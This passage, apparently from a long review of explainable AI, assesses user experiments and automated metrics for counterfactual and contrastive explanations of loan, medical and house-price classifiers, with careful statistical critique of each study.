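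The lender may also have reason to keep a complete map private, because it reproduces the whole decision policy. Khouna and colleagues warn that this could allow strategic manipulation and expose sensitive model behaviour. Giving each applicant only their own region reveals much less.

Exact search can worsen the problem Laugel and colleagues described, because the nearest approved box may be a pocket without real cases. LIRE, a faster method, considers only boxes that contain training rows. For Pima and a forest of 100 trees of depth 5, the February version of *Counterfactual Maps* put LIRE's answers at 10.2 times the minimum distance on average, and the later version, which compares total distances, put them at 2.4 times. Some of this excess, which Khouna and colleagues treat as error, comes from staying near real cases, and a physician might gladly accept it.

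A guarantee about the model also doesn't mean that a person can make the required change. The applicant who needs a co-applicant earning $1,752 to $2,322 may have nobody to ask. They can lock the co-applicant income column and search again, but only they can tell whether they could reach the next region.

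## Experiments on whether people understand and decide better

An explanation can describe the classifier correctly and still fail because the applicant misreads it. Developers rarely check for this. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method tested it with users.

Experimenters who do run such tests measure four different outcomes:

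- **Prediction:** people see new rows and say what the model's output will be.
- **Choosing a change:** people pick a change to a refused row that should bring approval.
- **Decisions:** people make the decision themselves, often with the model's advice, and the experimenter compares it with the right answer.
- **Satisfaction:** people rate how well they understood the explanation, or how much they liked or trusted it.

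Success on one of these measures doesn't imply success on the others. An applicant who reads "raise your income to 40" can choose a change that works without being able to predict the model's decision for a colleague with a debt of 25. The same applicant might be just as satisfied with a target of 38, even though the black box would still reject the application. Someone who can predict a model perfectly will still decide badly if they copy it when it is wrong.

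### Rules and examples in diabetes advice

For *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa and colleagues ran two experiments in the Netherlands, each with 45 people. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and received advice from a fictional system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as hours of sleep, temperature and planned exercise. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a contrastive rule, which named the deciding factor and gave the thresholds for the actual and the alternative advice. A third group saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where the alternative had.

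The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants saw 30 new ones without advice. They predicted what the system would advise and named the factor that would decide it.

The second experiment used different participants and tested their decisions. This time the system was wrong in a third of cases because some of its thresholds were off. For example, the correct rule was to give more insulin above 26 °C, but the system applied it only above 31 °C. Participants learned of such errors from feedback during practice, then made 30 decisions with the system's advice and explanation in view.

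Effect sizes below are partial eta squared, roughly the share of variation between people that the type of explanation accounts for. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

| Measure | Effect size | Rules compared with no explanation | Examples compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the deciding factor | 0.41 | better | no significant difference |
| Predicting the advice | about 0.06 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
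| Self-rated understanding | 0.26 | higher | no significant difference |
| Following the advice | 0.36 | more often | more often |
| Making the correct decision | 0.08 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The paper prints the same effect size for prediction as for naming the factor. This must be a misprint, so the table gives the value implied by the reported p-value of 0.264. An experiment with 45 people would usually miss a medium effect, so rules may still help with prediction even though this experiment didn't detect a benefit.

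Rules helped people recognise which factor mattered, although people without an explanation already got it right nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Rules also made people feel they understood the system, but across all participants, those who felt they understood it better were no better at predicting it (the correlation between self-rated understanding and correct predictions was −0.007).

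In the second experiment, participants who saw rules had a good chance to catch the errors, because the rule showed the system's threshold and the feedback had given them evidence of the true one. Yet they did not make significantly more correct decisions than participants who saw no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong.

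Their measure counts all the advice people followed, both right and wrong. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any advice, good or bad. If two thirds of the advice is right, their correct decisions rise by about 3 points, although they have learned nothing about when to trust the system. This could explain the small, non-significant gains in the experiment.

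The evidence that rules persuade people is also weaker than the evidence that examples do. The p-value is 0.049 for rules and below 0.001 for examples. The result for rules leaves out one participant who followed only a third of the advice, and Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion affected the outcome.

The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand to match rules they had chosen, so no surrogate error could mislead participants. Under these favourable conditions, the clearest objective benefit of a contrastive rule was that it helped people name the right factor.

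### Points and regions in loan decisions

VanNostrand and colleagues tested whether lay people do better with explanations that give a range of values, as rules and queries do, or a single altered row. A preliminary user study for *FACET* had favoured ranges. For the larger experiment, they recruited 264 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online panel, and asked them to imagine applying for a loan. They excluded twelve who failed attention or recall checks, leaving 252. A random forest had refused each application based on the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term.

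FACET supplied the explanations. About half the participants saw one value for each column, such as an income of $854. The others saw a range, such as $412 to $1,013. The researchers also varied the presentation, using a table, sentences or number lines. Each participant saw one of the six combinations and answered twelve questions, four of each kind:

- Which of two changes, if either, is most likely to get this application approved?
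- How likely is the model to accept this other application?
- In an application that the model has accepted, which value is most likely to cause a refusal if it changes slightly?

| Measure | Points | Regions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | 0.47 |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | 0.20 |
| Predictions made with confidence (out of 4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | 0.15 |

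Regions led to more correct answers than single points on all three kinds of question. Random guessing would give about 4.3 correct answers, assuming that "somewhat likely" and "very likely" count as the same prediction. People given a single point got only about one more right than that.

Their written comments suggest why. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the approved one. Closeness is an unreliable guide, since the two-column lender refuses (39.9, 10), which is almost identical to the approved row (40, 10), but approves (60, 0), which is far away. Of the 127 people who saw regions, 59 described checking whether values fell inside the ranges. Some of them counted how many ranges an application met and treated this as the chance of approval, although the guarantee holds only if the application meets all of them.

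The presentation format had no clear effect on the number of correct answers or on self-rated understanding, but people answered the questions faster with number lines (6.0 minutes on average) than with sentences (8.2 minutes). Foil trees and similar methods usually put their rules into words, which may be the slowest format to read.

The explanation stayed on the screen during the questions, so the scores measure how well people can use an explanation in front of them, not what they learned about the model. The questions also suited explanations that show regions. For the third kind of question, the researchers took an approved application and moved one value close to the end of the approved range. People who saw the range could look for the value nearest its limit, but people who saw a point had no limit to compare with. The result is still informative, because a real applicant would also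 have the explanation at hand and would need to know how far each value can move.

However, a FACET region can end because another approved region begins there. A participant who learned to assume that approval stops at the end of a range would give the expected answer to such a question but could misjudge a real application.

The questions about changes come closest to testing whether people can choose a change that works. But participants picked from ready-made options and did not have to devise a change they could carry out. The experiment also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether single points helped. It did not test several points together, which might have narrowed the gap. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a loan experiment by Bove and co-authors in which people understood more from several counterfactual examples than from one.

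A further 69 of the 252 participants found the recommended values confusing. Some recommendations were to reduce income or ask for a larger loan, and one participant wrote that "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense". Participants in the diabetes experiments similarly complained that the explanations lacked a causal reason. A contrastive rule describes where the output changes but cannot justify the lender's policy.

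The two studies appear to disagree about whether people know how well they understand. VanNostrand and colleagues found that self-rated understanding and confidence both predicted the number of correct answers. But their regression pooled people who saw points with people who saw regions, and those who saw regions scored higher on all three measures. This difference would produce part of the association even if individuals had no insight into their own understanding.

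### House prices, with a no-explanation group

Röber and colleagues compared points and ranges again in early 2025, and they added a group that saw SHAP values and a group that saw no explanation. Their 236 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The AI was a random forest that estimated house prices from ten features. Since its output is a number, there is no second label to serve as the foil, so the counterfactuals showed what would lower the price by 50,000. The experiment had three stages:

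1. For 20 houses, participants saw the AI's price and its explanation, then estimated the true price. They learned the true price after each answer.
2. For another 20 houses, they saw neither. They estimated both the true price and the AI's price, and then saw both, along with the explanation.
3. For 30 more houses, they chose whether to give their own estimate or let the AI answer. Half of these cases hid three of the ten features.

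For the first stage, the table gives the difference in error between each group and the people without an explanation, in standard deviations of a transformed error. A negative number means the group had a smaller error.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | −0.097 | 0.163 |
| Single point | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Range | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only the range group differed significantly from the group without an explanation, and the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. The gap between ranges and points is just 0.04, with p-values on opposite sides of the usual threshold. Röber and colleagues nevertheless describe this as clear evidence that ranges are superior.

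They also treat the smaller error as a sign that people understood the model better, but participants may have simply moved their estimates closer to the AI's price, which was on the screen. This would usually have reduced their error even if they did not understand the model, because the AI tended to make smaller errors than participants did on their own. In the second stage, where participants could not see the AI's price before answering, no explanation significantly improved their estimates of either price. Similarly, in the diabetes experiment, explanations did not measurably help people predict the advice in new situations.

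In the third stage, people who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than those without explanations when all ten features were visible. With three features hidden, the groups did not differ significantly. Relying on the AI was mostly sensible in this task because it was usually more accurate. But the experimenters did not vary its accuracy, so we can't tell from this result whether ranges would help people reject a bad estimate. In the diabetes experiment, where a third of the advice was bad, greater reliance brought no significant improvement.

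Several differences could explain why regions had a large advantage over points in the loan experiment but no clear advantage here. In the second stage, people had to remember what they had learned from earlier explanations instead of reading the current one. They also had to track ten features instead of four. Each range covered only a tenth of the feature's full scale, so it gave little more information than a single point. Pay may also matter, since participants received £1.50 for about 25 minutes, while VanNostrand and colleagues paid an average of $5.07 for about 20. Poorly paid people may answer carelessly, which would hide real differences between explanations.

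### Contrasts that teach a skill

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for decisions that people make on their own. In the online experiment, 628 participants chose the most suitable exercise for fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, and liked indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates for her.

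An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call unilateral, lists everything in favour of pilates: its intensity, benefits and group setting. The contrastive explanation starts with resistance training, which many people would choose, and explains that although it may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out anything on which the two exercises do not differ.

The experiment had five groups:

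- no AI support
- a unilateral explanation
- a contrast with the choice that a model of human decisions predicted
- a contrast with a randomly selected exercise
- a contrast with the participant's own choice, which they had to enter before seeing the AI's suggestion

Explanations that contrasted with the choice the system predicted a person would make improved people's independent skill significantly more than unilateral explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. Explanations that contrasted with the person's own choice did not differ significantly from those using the predicted choice in learning or accuracy. However, people felt more competent and more in control when the system predicted their choice than when they had to choose first and then be corrected.

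When nobody names a foil, the foil tree uses the model's second most likely class by default. Buçinca and colleagues object that a foil chosen from the model may not match what the person had in mind, and propose predicting the person's answer instead. A lender with three labels could do the same by recording which outcome refused applicants had expected.

The evidence that the right foil matters is weaker than the main result. People learned more from predicted foils than from random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the format, which is shorter and makes people consider two options. The experiment also measured only short-term learning, and its explanations contrast two choices for the same person, with no altered row or threshold. The results show that a contrast can teach people to make a decision, but a rule about a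 lender's income limit may not teach anyone to judge credit risk.

### Which contrast to show

Other experiments vary the kind of counterfactual, often in an invented setting where participants have no prior knowledge. In Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023), *Let's go to the Alien Zoo*, players choose plants to feed to fictional creatures, and a model determines how well the creatures do. Players who saw counterfactual examples performed better than players who saw no explanations, and rated the system more usable.

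Kuhl and co-authors used such a game in 2022 to compare the closest counterfactual examples with plausible ones, which resemble real data. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, players learned faster from the closest examples, which raises doubts about benchmarks that reward plausibility. The closest examples probably helped more because they lie near the boundary and so show more precisely where the output changes. The best example to learn from may not be the best one to act on, though, because a loan applicant who aims for the closest example and falls slightly short will be refused again.

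*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to compare DiCE with UFCE (User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanation), which Suffian had helped to develop. Both methods let users customise their counterfactuals. Explanations from UFCE improved task performance, comprehension, satisfaction and trust, and players relied on its suggestions significantly more than on DiCE's. But only 70 of the 101 recruits remained in the analysis, and 24 of those 70 were in the group without explanations, which left 46 across the two methods. If frustrated players were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the comparison would be biased.

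The wording of an explanation may matter less than people's preferences suggest. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, illustrate two ways to explain why an application was refused. The counterfactual explanation is that a request for a lower amount would have succeeded, and the causal one is that the amount requested was high. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) compared these two forms using a simulated AI that judged whether people were under the legal alcohol limit for driving. According to Kuhl and colleagues' summary, both forms helped people predict the AI's decisions better than no explanation did. People predicted only slightly more accurately with the counterfactual form than with the causal one, but they found it more satisfying and trustworthy.

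Warren and co-authors found that people understood the system better when counterfactuals changed a categorical feature, such as a yes-or-no value, than when they changed a continuous one. Most thresholds in contrastive rules concern continuous columns, such as income and debt, so people may need more help with them, perhaps a number line.

Not every experiment found a benefit. Kuhl and colleagues cite work by Dai and co-authors in which counterfactual explanations did no better than plain descriptions in performance or ratings of helpfulness. In a 2009 experiment by Lim and co-authors, people who received "why not" explanations gained some understanding of a system's rules, but only those who received "why" explanations did consistently better across several measures. This supports explaining both why the classifier gave its answer and why it did not give another, as LORE and Quest do.

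### Testing explanations that may be wrong

None of these experiments measured what happens when people are given a wrong rule from a surrogate tree. FACET's regions are guaranteed to be valid, and the diabetes rules matched the system by design. Kuhl and colleagues criticise handwritten explanations for leaving out the variability of real methods. In LORE's original tests, about 41% of the counterfactual examples were invalid. If explanations make people more willing to follow a system, an applicant given an invalid one could spend months making the suggested changes and still be refused.

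The participants also had little at stake. They did not need the loan or the insulin, and they did not have to act on a suggestion to raise their income. Van der Waa and colleagues recruited people without diabetes because patients differ in what they know and may hold misconceptions. This made the groups easier to compare, but real explanations have to work for patients with those differences and misconceptions.

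An experiment could test the missing case with the two-column lender. Half of the refused participants would see the true rule, with an income limit of 40, and the other half would see the surrogate's rule, with a limit of 38. Each participant would choose a new income and debt, pay a small fee for every change, and earn a bonus only if the black box approved the result. The experimenters could count how many applications failed because of the surrogate's error and how many failed because people misread a correct rule. Another group could be allowed to query the black box before committing, to test whether people use this check when they have it.

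## A test of counterfactual metrics against human ratings

Experiments with people take time and money, so most papers on counterfactual methods score explanations with automated metrics, such as how many of a row's columns the counterfactual changes and by how much. The benchmarks that compared T-CREx with its competitors also used these metrics. But better scores mean better explanations only if the metrics track something people value.

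In March 2026, researchers at Bielefeld University tested whether automated metrics for counterfactuals agree with human ratings. They trained XGBoost classifiers on three tables, covering mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They generated 85 counterfactual examples, 25 to 30 per table, with a single prototype-guided method, which pulls the altered row towards a typical row with the foil. Then 167 online participants answered five rating questions on qualities such as plausibility, sufficiency of detail and satisfaction. The researchers compared these ratings, and a combined rating, with seven automated metrics.

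### The seven metrics

Suppose a refused applicant has an income of 35 and a debt of 10, both in thousands, and four years in the job. The altered row has an income of 42, a debt of 8 and the same four years. Two of the metrics compare the rows column by column:

sparsity = Σ [xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ] = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2

proximity = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| = 7 + 2 + 0 = 9

Sparsity counts the changed columns, and proximity adds up the sizes of the changes. Despite the names, lower is better on both. Furman and colleagues express sparsity as the fraction of columns changed, which is 2/3 here. Proximity depends on the units, so recording income in single pounds would raise it from 9 to 7,002. Dividing each change by its column's range (40 for income, 30 for debt) removes this dependence and gives 0.242.

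The trust score looks at where the altered row ends up:

trust score = d_other / d_pred

The trust score is d_other divided by d_pred. d_pred is the average distance from the altered row to its three nearest training rows in the class the model now predicts for it, and d_other is the same average for the nearest other class. If the altered application is now predicted as approved and is 0.10 from approved rows and 0.15 from refused ones, it scores 1.5. A row right at the boundary will often score close to 1, so the trust score tends to improve as the row moves further past the boundary, while proximity is better if the row stops there.

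Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, designed the trust score to flag predictions that are likely to be wrong, not to measure the quality of explanations. Their version first removes outliers from each class, although they skipped this step on larger datasets.

The other four metrics are easier to describe in words.

| Metric | What it measures | Better value |
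|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Average distance from the altered row to its five nearest training rows | Lower |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed columns are to one another in the data | Higher |
| Oracle score | XGBoost's probability for the foil, multiplied by a separate random forest's | Higher |
| Completeness | Of the SHAP importance held by the five top-ranked columns, the share belonging to columns that changed | Higher |

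### Different preferences on different tables

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. The results look quite different when each table is considered separately.

| Table | Metrics that stood out | Correlations with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Sparsity, proximity, closeness, diversity | −0.38 to −0.64 |
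| Obesity | Diversity, trust score, completeness | 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None | Weak, in both directions |

On the mushroom data, people preferred fewer and smaller changes, as the designers of these metrics would expect. On the obesity data, they seemed to prefer explanations that changed unrelated columns and the columns most important to the model. The Bielefeld researchers interpret this as a preference for more informative explanations. They suggest the number of labels may matter, because the obesity model has seven and the other two models have two each.

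The four mushroom results are less independent than they look. The standard mushroom table has only categorical features, and if every changed category adds the same amount to the distance, proximity and sparsity measure the same thing on different scales.

Diversity correlated negatively with ratings on one table and positively on another, so combining the tables would largely cancel out the correlations. A pooled correlation near zero therefore doesn't mean that people were indifferent to diversity. Pooling can also create a correlation if explanations from one table have both higher trust scores and higher ratings, which may have happened in the loan experiment in the previous section. Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.307 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings.

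### Combining the metrics

Papers often report several metrics, assuming that together they give a fuller picture. To test this, the Bielefeld researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics. For each combination, they trained five kinds of model to predict the ratings and scored them with cross-validated R-squared. They split the explanations into five batches, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every batch had been used for testing.

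R-squared is 1 minus the model's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average. A negative value means the model did worse than guessing the average. Suppose three test explanations have ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Always guessing 4 gives a total squared error of 2. A model that predicts 4.5, 4 and 3.5 has a total squared error of 4.5, so its R-squared is 1 − 4.5/2, or −1.25.

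Linear regression averaged almost exactly that in the study (−1.253). XGBoost averaged −1.874, a nearest-neighbour model −0.887 and a random forest −0.474. The fifth model, a generalised additive model, often failed to produce a fit.

The scores are this low partly because the dataset is small. Each model learned from only 20 to 24 explanations, and a linear regression with all seven metrics has to estimate eight numbers from them. Standard software also typically calculates R-squared separately for each test batch, using that batch's own average as the baseline, which is hard to beat because no model can know it in advance. With batches of five or six and roughly normal ratings, always guessing the training average would score between about −0.4 and −0.6. If the study calculated R-squared this way, its random forests on average did about as well as that guess.

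The paper illustrates the pattern with satisfaction ratings on the heart disease data, which it describes as representative. The random forest had a positive score for 95 of the 127 combinations of metrics, and its average of 0.067 was clearly better than the overall average of −0.474. The best combination used three metrics and reached about 0.33, but because it was the best of 127 attempts, it would probably do worse on new explanations. Performance fell as the number of metrics rose beyond three or four.

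### How much the study could detect

With 25 to 30 explanations in a table, a correlation must be larger than about 0.36 to 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. The true correlation has to be about 0.5, which is large by convention, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The heart disease results are therefore compatible with a real but moderate preference for smaller changes. The researchers would have needed about 85 explanations per table to detect a correlation of 0.3 with the same reliability, and about 190 to detect one of 0.2. More participants would have made each average rating more precise but would not have added explanations.

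Small studies also tend to exaggerate the correlations that reach significance. The researchers calculated 42 correlations per table (seven metrics for each of six ratings), of which about two would pass the 5% threshold by chance alone. But chance is unlikely to explain the reversal in diversity's correlations, because even the values closest to zero in the reported ranges, −0.38 for mushrooms and 0.37 for obesity, are further apart than sampling error would usually produce.

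Using a single generation method could also have hidden a relationship between the metrics and the ratings. If the method mostly produces small changes close to typical rows, participants see few counterfactuals with bad scores. A test that included distant or crowded counterfactuals might find stronger correlations. The participants were lay people, and the researchers did not test their knowledge of mushrooms, obesity or heart disease. A cardiologist could easily reject a change that a lay person finds plausible.

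The diabetes and drink-driving experiments in the previous section showed that a high rating is not evidence of understanding either. So even if the Bielefeld study had found a metric that predicted ratings perfectly, it would not have shown that the metric predicted understanding.

### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

People's satisfaction with an explanation is much easier to predict from their other opinions of it. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 30 counterfactual scenarios from 206 people and excluded ten of these people for careless answers. Each person rated satisfaction and seven other qualities, including whether the changes were feasible and would work.

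Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, then used the seven ratings to predict satisfaction. A linear regression reached an R-squared of 0.737 when they split the data at random and 0.721 on scenarios left out of training. Feasibility and trust were the strongest predictors. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point on either (on a scale of 1 to 6) was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction. Without these two predictors, R-squared fell to 0.580.

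"Trust" here means agreement that the suggested changes "would bring about the desired outcome", and is unrelated to the trust score. Satisfaction means agreement that the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome". These statements are so similar that someone who agrees with one will usually agree with the other, which accounts for some of the high R-squared.

The researchers also deliberately varied the advice in the scenarios. In some, the advice was to change age or have a lower level of education, and in others it was to get a pay rise of €1,000 or €10,000. Obviously bad advice gets low ratings on almost every criterion, so the ratings are correlated. The same people also rated both the training and test scenarios, so a tendency to give high or low marks carried over from one to the other.

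The regression had 4,704 sets of ratings to learn from, while the Bielefeld models had 20 to 24 explanations, so the gap between 0.72 and the negative Bielefeld scores doesn't measure how much better human ratings are than formulas. The comparison does point to something missing from the formulas, though, because people care whether they could make a change and none of the seven Bielefeld metrics measures this. For example, an income rise from 35 to 42 thousand gets the same proximity score for someone expecting a promotion as for someone on a fixed pension.

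### Distance and willingness to act

Larger experiments suggest that distance matters for some questions but not others. In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima asked 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan to submit their details for a fictional application. Two weeks later, everyone received a refusal and five suggested profiles that would supposedly have succeeded. Participants rated whether each profile was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would act on it.

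Neither sparsity nor proximity was related to how reasonable people found the explanation. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Some people found small changes easy to make but hard to believe. One participant wrote "That's it?" after being told that a university degree would have secured the loan.

This scepticism was justified, because the fictional lender refused everyone for requesting too large a loan for their income, and the researchers had left income out of the profiles. The changes shown did not reflect the reason for the refusal. People might find a small change more convincing if it had actually changed the decision.

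Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, had people choose between two ways of getting a loan. In a pilot with 20 people, participants chose the option with the smaller distance about 64% of the time and the one with fewer changes about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. But in every pair, the researchers compared plain distance with a version that used their own weights for how hard each column is to change. The 64% therefore measures preference for plain distance over those particular weights, and it may not apply to other pairs.

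In the main study, 41 people each made 25 choices, from which the researchers estimated personal weights:

weighted proximity = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

A large weight wᵢ means the person finds column i hard to change. For an applicant who finds income three times as hard to change as debt, the altered row from earlier has a weighted proximity of 3 × 0.175 + 0.067, or 0.592. In a second session, participants chose the option with the lower proximity under their own weights over the one with the lower unweighted proximity 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on how much they could change. One said an income rise of more than 20% was unrealistic because it would require a new job. Most participants came through university mailing lists and personal contacts, so other applicants may have different limits, but the method doesn't assume that everyone has the same ones.

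Asking every applicant to make 25 choices is impractical, and some researchers are trying language models as stand-ins. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) found that costs learned from pairwise comparisons performed best, but only with extra comparisons labelled by language models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 language models, and the answers from all of them indicated more willingness to carry out closer plans, with rank correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. The direction matches the Japanese result, but the test used different loan data and asked only about willingness to act. A language model also has no job or savings, so it can't replace an applicant's knowledge of what they could change.

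### Ranking methods by distance and sparsity

Ranking methods by distance and sparsity shows which ones propose smaller and fewer changes. This is useful if researchers first confirm that the black box gives the foil to each altered row, and the Bielefeld study is too small to justify dropping such rankings. But a ranking doesn't show whether people will prefer the top-ranked method, understand it better or follow its advice, and adding more metrics of the same kind wouldn't show this either. *RecourseBench* lets users of its web interface sort methods by preset profiles with names such as "Quality", and a label like that needs supporting evidence from people.

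In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and colleagues propose scoring advice by multiplying whether each person follows the recommendation by how much they benefit if they do, and averaging the results. Suppose 70% of applicants would make the small changes method A recommends, but the black box approves only 60% of the altered rows. If willingness and approval are unrelated, 42% of applicants get the loan. Method B recommends larger changes that only 50% would make, but the black box approves all of the altered rows, so 50% get the loan. A ranking by distance would put A first because its changes are smaller, even though more applicants get the loan with B.
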